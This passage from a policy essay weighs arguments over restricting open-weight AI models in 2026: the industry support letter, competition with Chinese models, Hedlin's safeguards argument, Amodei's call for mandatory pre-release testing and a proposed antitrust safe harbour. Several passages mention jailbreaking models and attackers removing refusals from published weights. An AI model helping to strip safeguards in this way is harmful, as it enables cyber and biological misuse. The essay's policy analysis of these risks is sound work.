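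Most of the signers have something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models, and Microsoft rents out servers. Support from Google and OpenAI is more surprising because they sell mostly closed models, yet both signed the letter within days, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Just before that, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) had described the two companies as sharing a more critical position. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", and Fortune (2026) asked whether such support was genuine. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model.

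Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in the most advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that he misunderstands how markets create value. Ball has a point about investment, since some open-weight labs report trouble raising money. But Chinese companies have kept publishing strong models, so the effect can't be decisive everywhere.

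### Would restrictions send users to Chinese models?

Opponents often argue that restrictions would only change whose models people use. One version of this argument, published in Just Security, is that most governments, universities and startups can't afford to build a frontier model, so they would build on Chinese ones if American developers stopped publishing weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models at home would give other countries the lead.

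Chinese models are popular. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, counts more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and says this is more than the number derived from Meta's and Google's models combined. Google's count of over 100,000 Gemma variants makes that comparison doubtful, unless the two organisations count differently. Price seems to matter more than nationality. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

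These figures show that substitutes exist, but they don't measure what a restriction would do, because Chinese models became popular while American developers were free to publish. The R Street Institute argues that the June shutdown gave Chinese developers a boost. A lasting rise in the use of their models among Anthropic's former customers, rather than a quick return to Claude, would support that. China's draft controls also weaken the argument, because users would have fewer Chinese models to move to if Beijing held back its best weights.

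*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) responds to the same competition by recommending more American support for open models, adjusted export controls and incentives for permissive licences. It focuses on national influence, which a model can spread whether or not its safeguards last.

### Could restricting access make people less safe?

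Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States is well placed to find ways of removing dangerous abilities from open models and making safeguards hard to strip out, because it has about 75% of the world's computing capacity and many of its safety researchers. The country could spread these methods by publishing models that use them, and share them with China much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If it stopped publishing open models, the world would be left with models whose developers may take less care.

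Hedlin also thinks that two countries with strong open models could agree on common standards more easily. An American proposal to limit open models would look like an attack on China's industry if the United States had none of its own at the frontier.

Hedlin suggests that the government build up the American supply of open models by promising in advance to pay for those that meet set standards of performance and safety. It would have to commit tens of billions of dollars, but would pay only on delivery. Federal agencies could also prefer open models where they need to customise a model, and closed labs could sell open-weight developers the right to distil their models.

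The argument depends on American developers finding safeguards that survive tampering, which they have not done for the most capable models. Filtering training data is the best candidate, but it didn't clearly work in gpt-oss. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, cites government tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. That difference matters to a business that uses a model as published, but an attacker can remove the refusals from both kinds.

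Even a lasting safeguard would protect people only from misuse of the model that has it. Someone planning an attack would choose the most useful model available, so a safer American release wouldn't stop them from using a dangerous Chinese one. Hedlin's plan would reduce this risk only if Chinese developers adopted the same methods. If they did, that would be strong evidence for the plan. If they kept publishing models like GLM-5.3 after better methods became available, the plan would mainly benefit ordinary users.

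### Publish unless testing finds a danger

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a ban on open-weight models in a statement on 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout from the industry letter. Amodei describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would achieve little, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

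Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. Published weights have little to do with this fear, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to stop companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale.

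The second fear is misuse, especially cyberattacks and biological attacks, along with models that don't behave as intended. To address this, Amodei wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The industry proposals that Amodei welcomes would exempt weaker models from startups and universities. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open models safer.

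The statement leaves out what should happen to a model that fails the test. If the developer could publish it anyway, the test would only be a warning. If not, the policy would amount to a ban on some open-weight models, based on what they can do rather than where they come from. The developer of a closed model that failed could still release it behind filters and account checks, an option that wouldn't exist for an open model.

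Amodei and the letter's signers disagree most clearly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei expects biology to favour attackers, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. In software, by contrast, a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within days of finding it. A single rule for open weights could therefore suit one field but not the other.

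The position depends on tests that can find dangerous capabilities before release, including those that appear only after someone retrains the model. The tests would have failed seriously if a model passed them and then gave people substantial help with an attack. Tests can also be too cautious. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, then published it, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. If regulators blocked several models and equally capable ones released elsewhere did no harm, the threshold for blocking a release would be too low.

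Amodei acknowledges that testing would also have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to a limited arrangement on biological weapons because it is also at risk. Without one, American tests would bind American developers, but people could still download a Chinese model that had never passed them.

Anthropic's interests deserve the same scrutiny as Nvidia's, because it sells closed models and tighter chip controls would hold back some of its competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that heavier scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. But people without a closed model to sell have reached conclusions similar to Anthropic's. The Tech Policy Press commentary calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should reduce foreseeable risks to an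 acceptable level. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also look for an approach between fully open and fully closed release in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

### A legal safe harbour in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that Congress give AI labs a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for conduct that meets set conditions, so that they can cooperate on security threats without the risk of violating antitrust law. The leading American labs want to cooperate on these threats, which include the theft and distillation of their models. In return, any lab that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

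The protection would cover antitrust claims and wouldn't excuse a developer whose published model helped someone commit a crime. But the risk evaluation would let a lab meet its commitment without publishing something dangerous.

The proposal rests on the Manhattan Institute's claim that developers choose Chinese models largely for their price, which is low because many companies can host them and compete. The institute also blames American labs for releasing open models too irregularly for anyone to plan around the next one. It would count against this diagnosis if American labs released open models regularly and still failed to win users, or if they turned down the offer because they valued their secrets more than the right to cooperate.

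The schedule is also a problem. Open models lag closed ones by only a few months in cyber ability, so year-old versions would probably be weaker at hacking than the Chinese models they were supposed to replace. Four-month-old versions might compete well, but they might also be about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, which would give an independent evaluator reason to block their release. Labs might avoid this by removing only the hacking ability, if they can separate it from ordinary programming skill.
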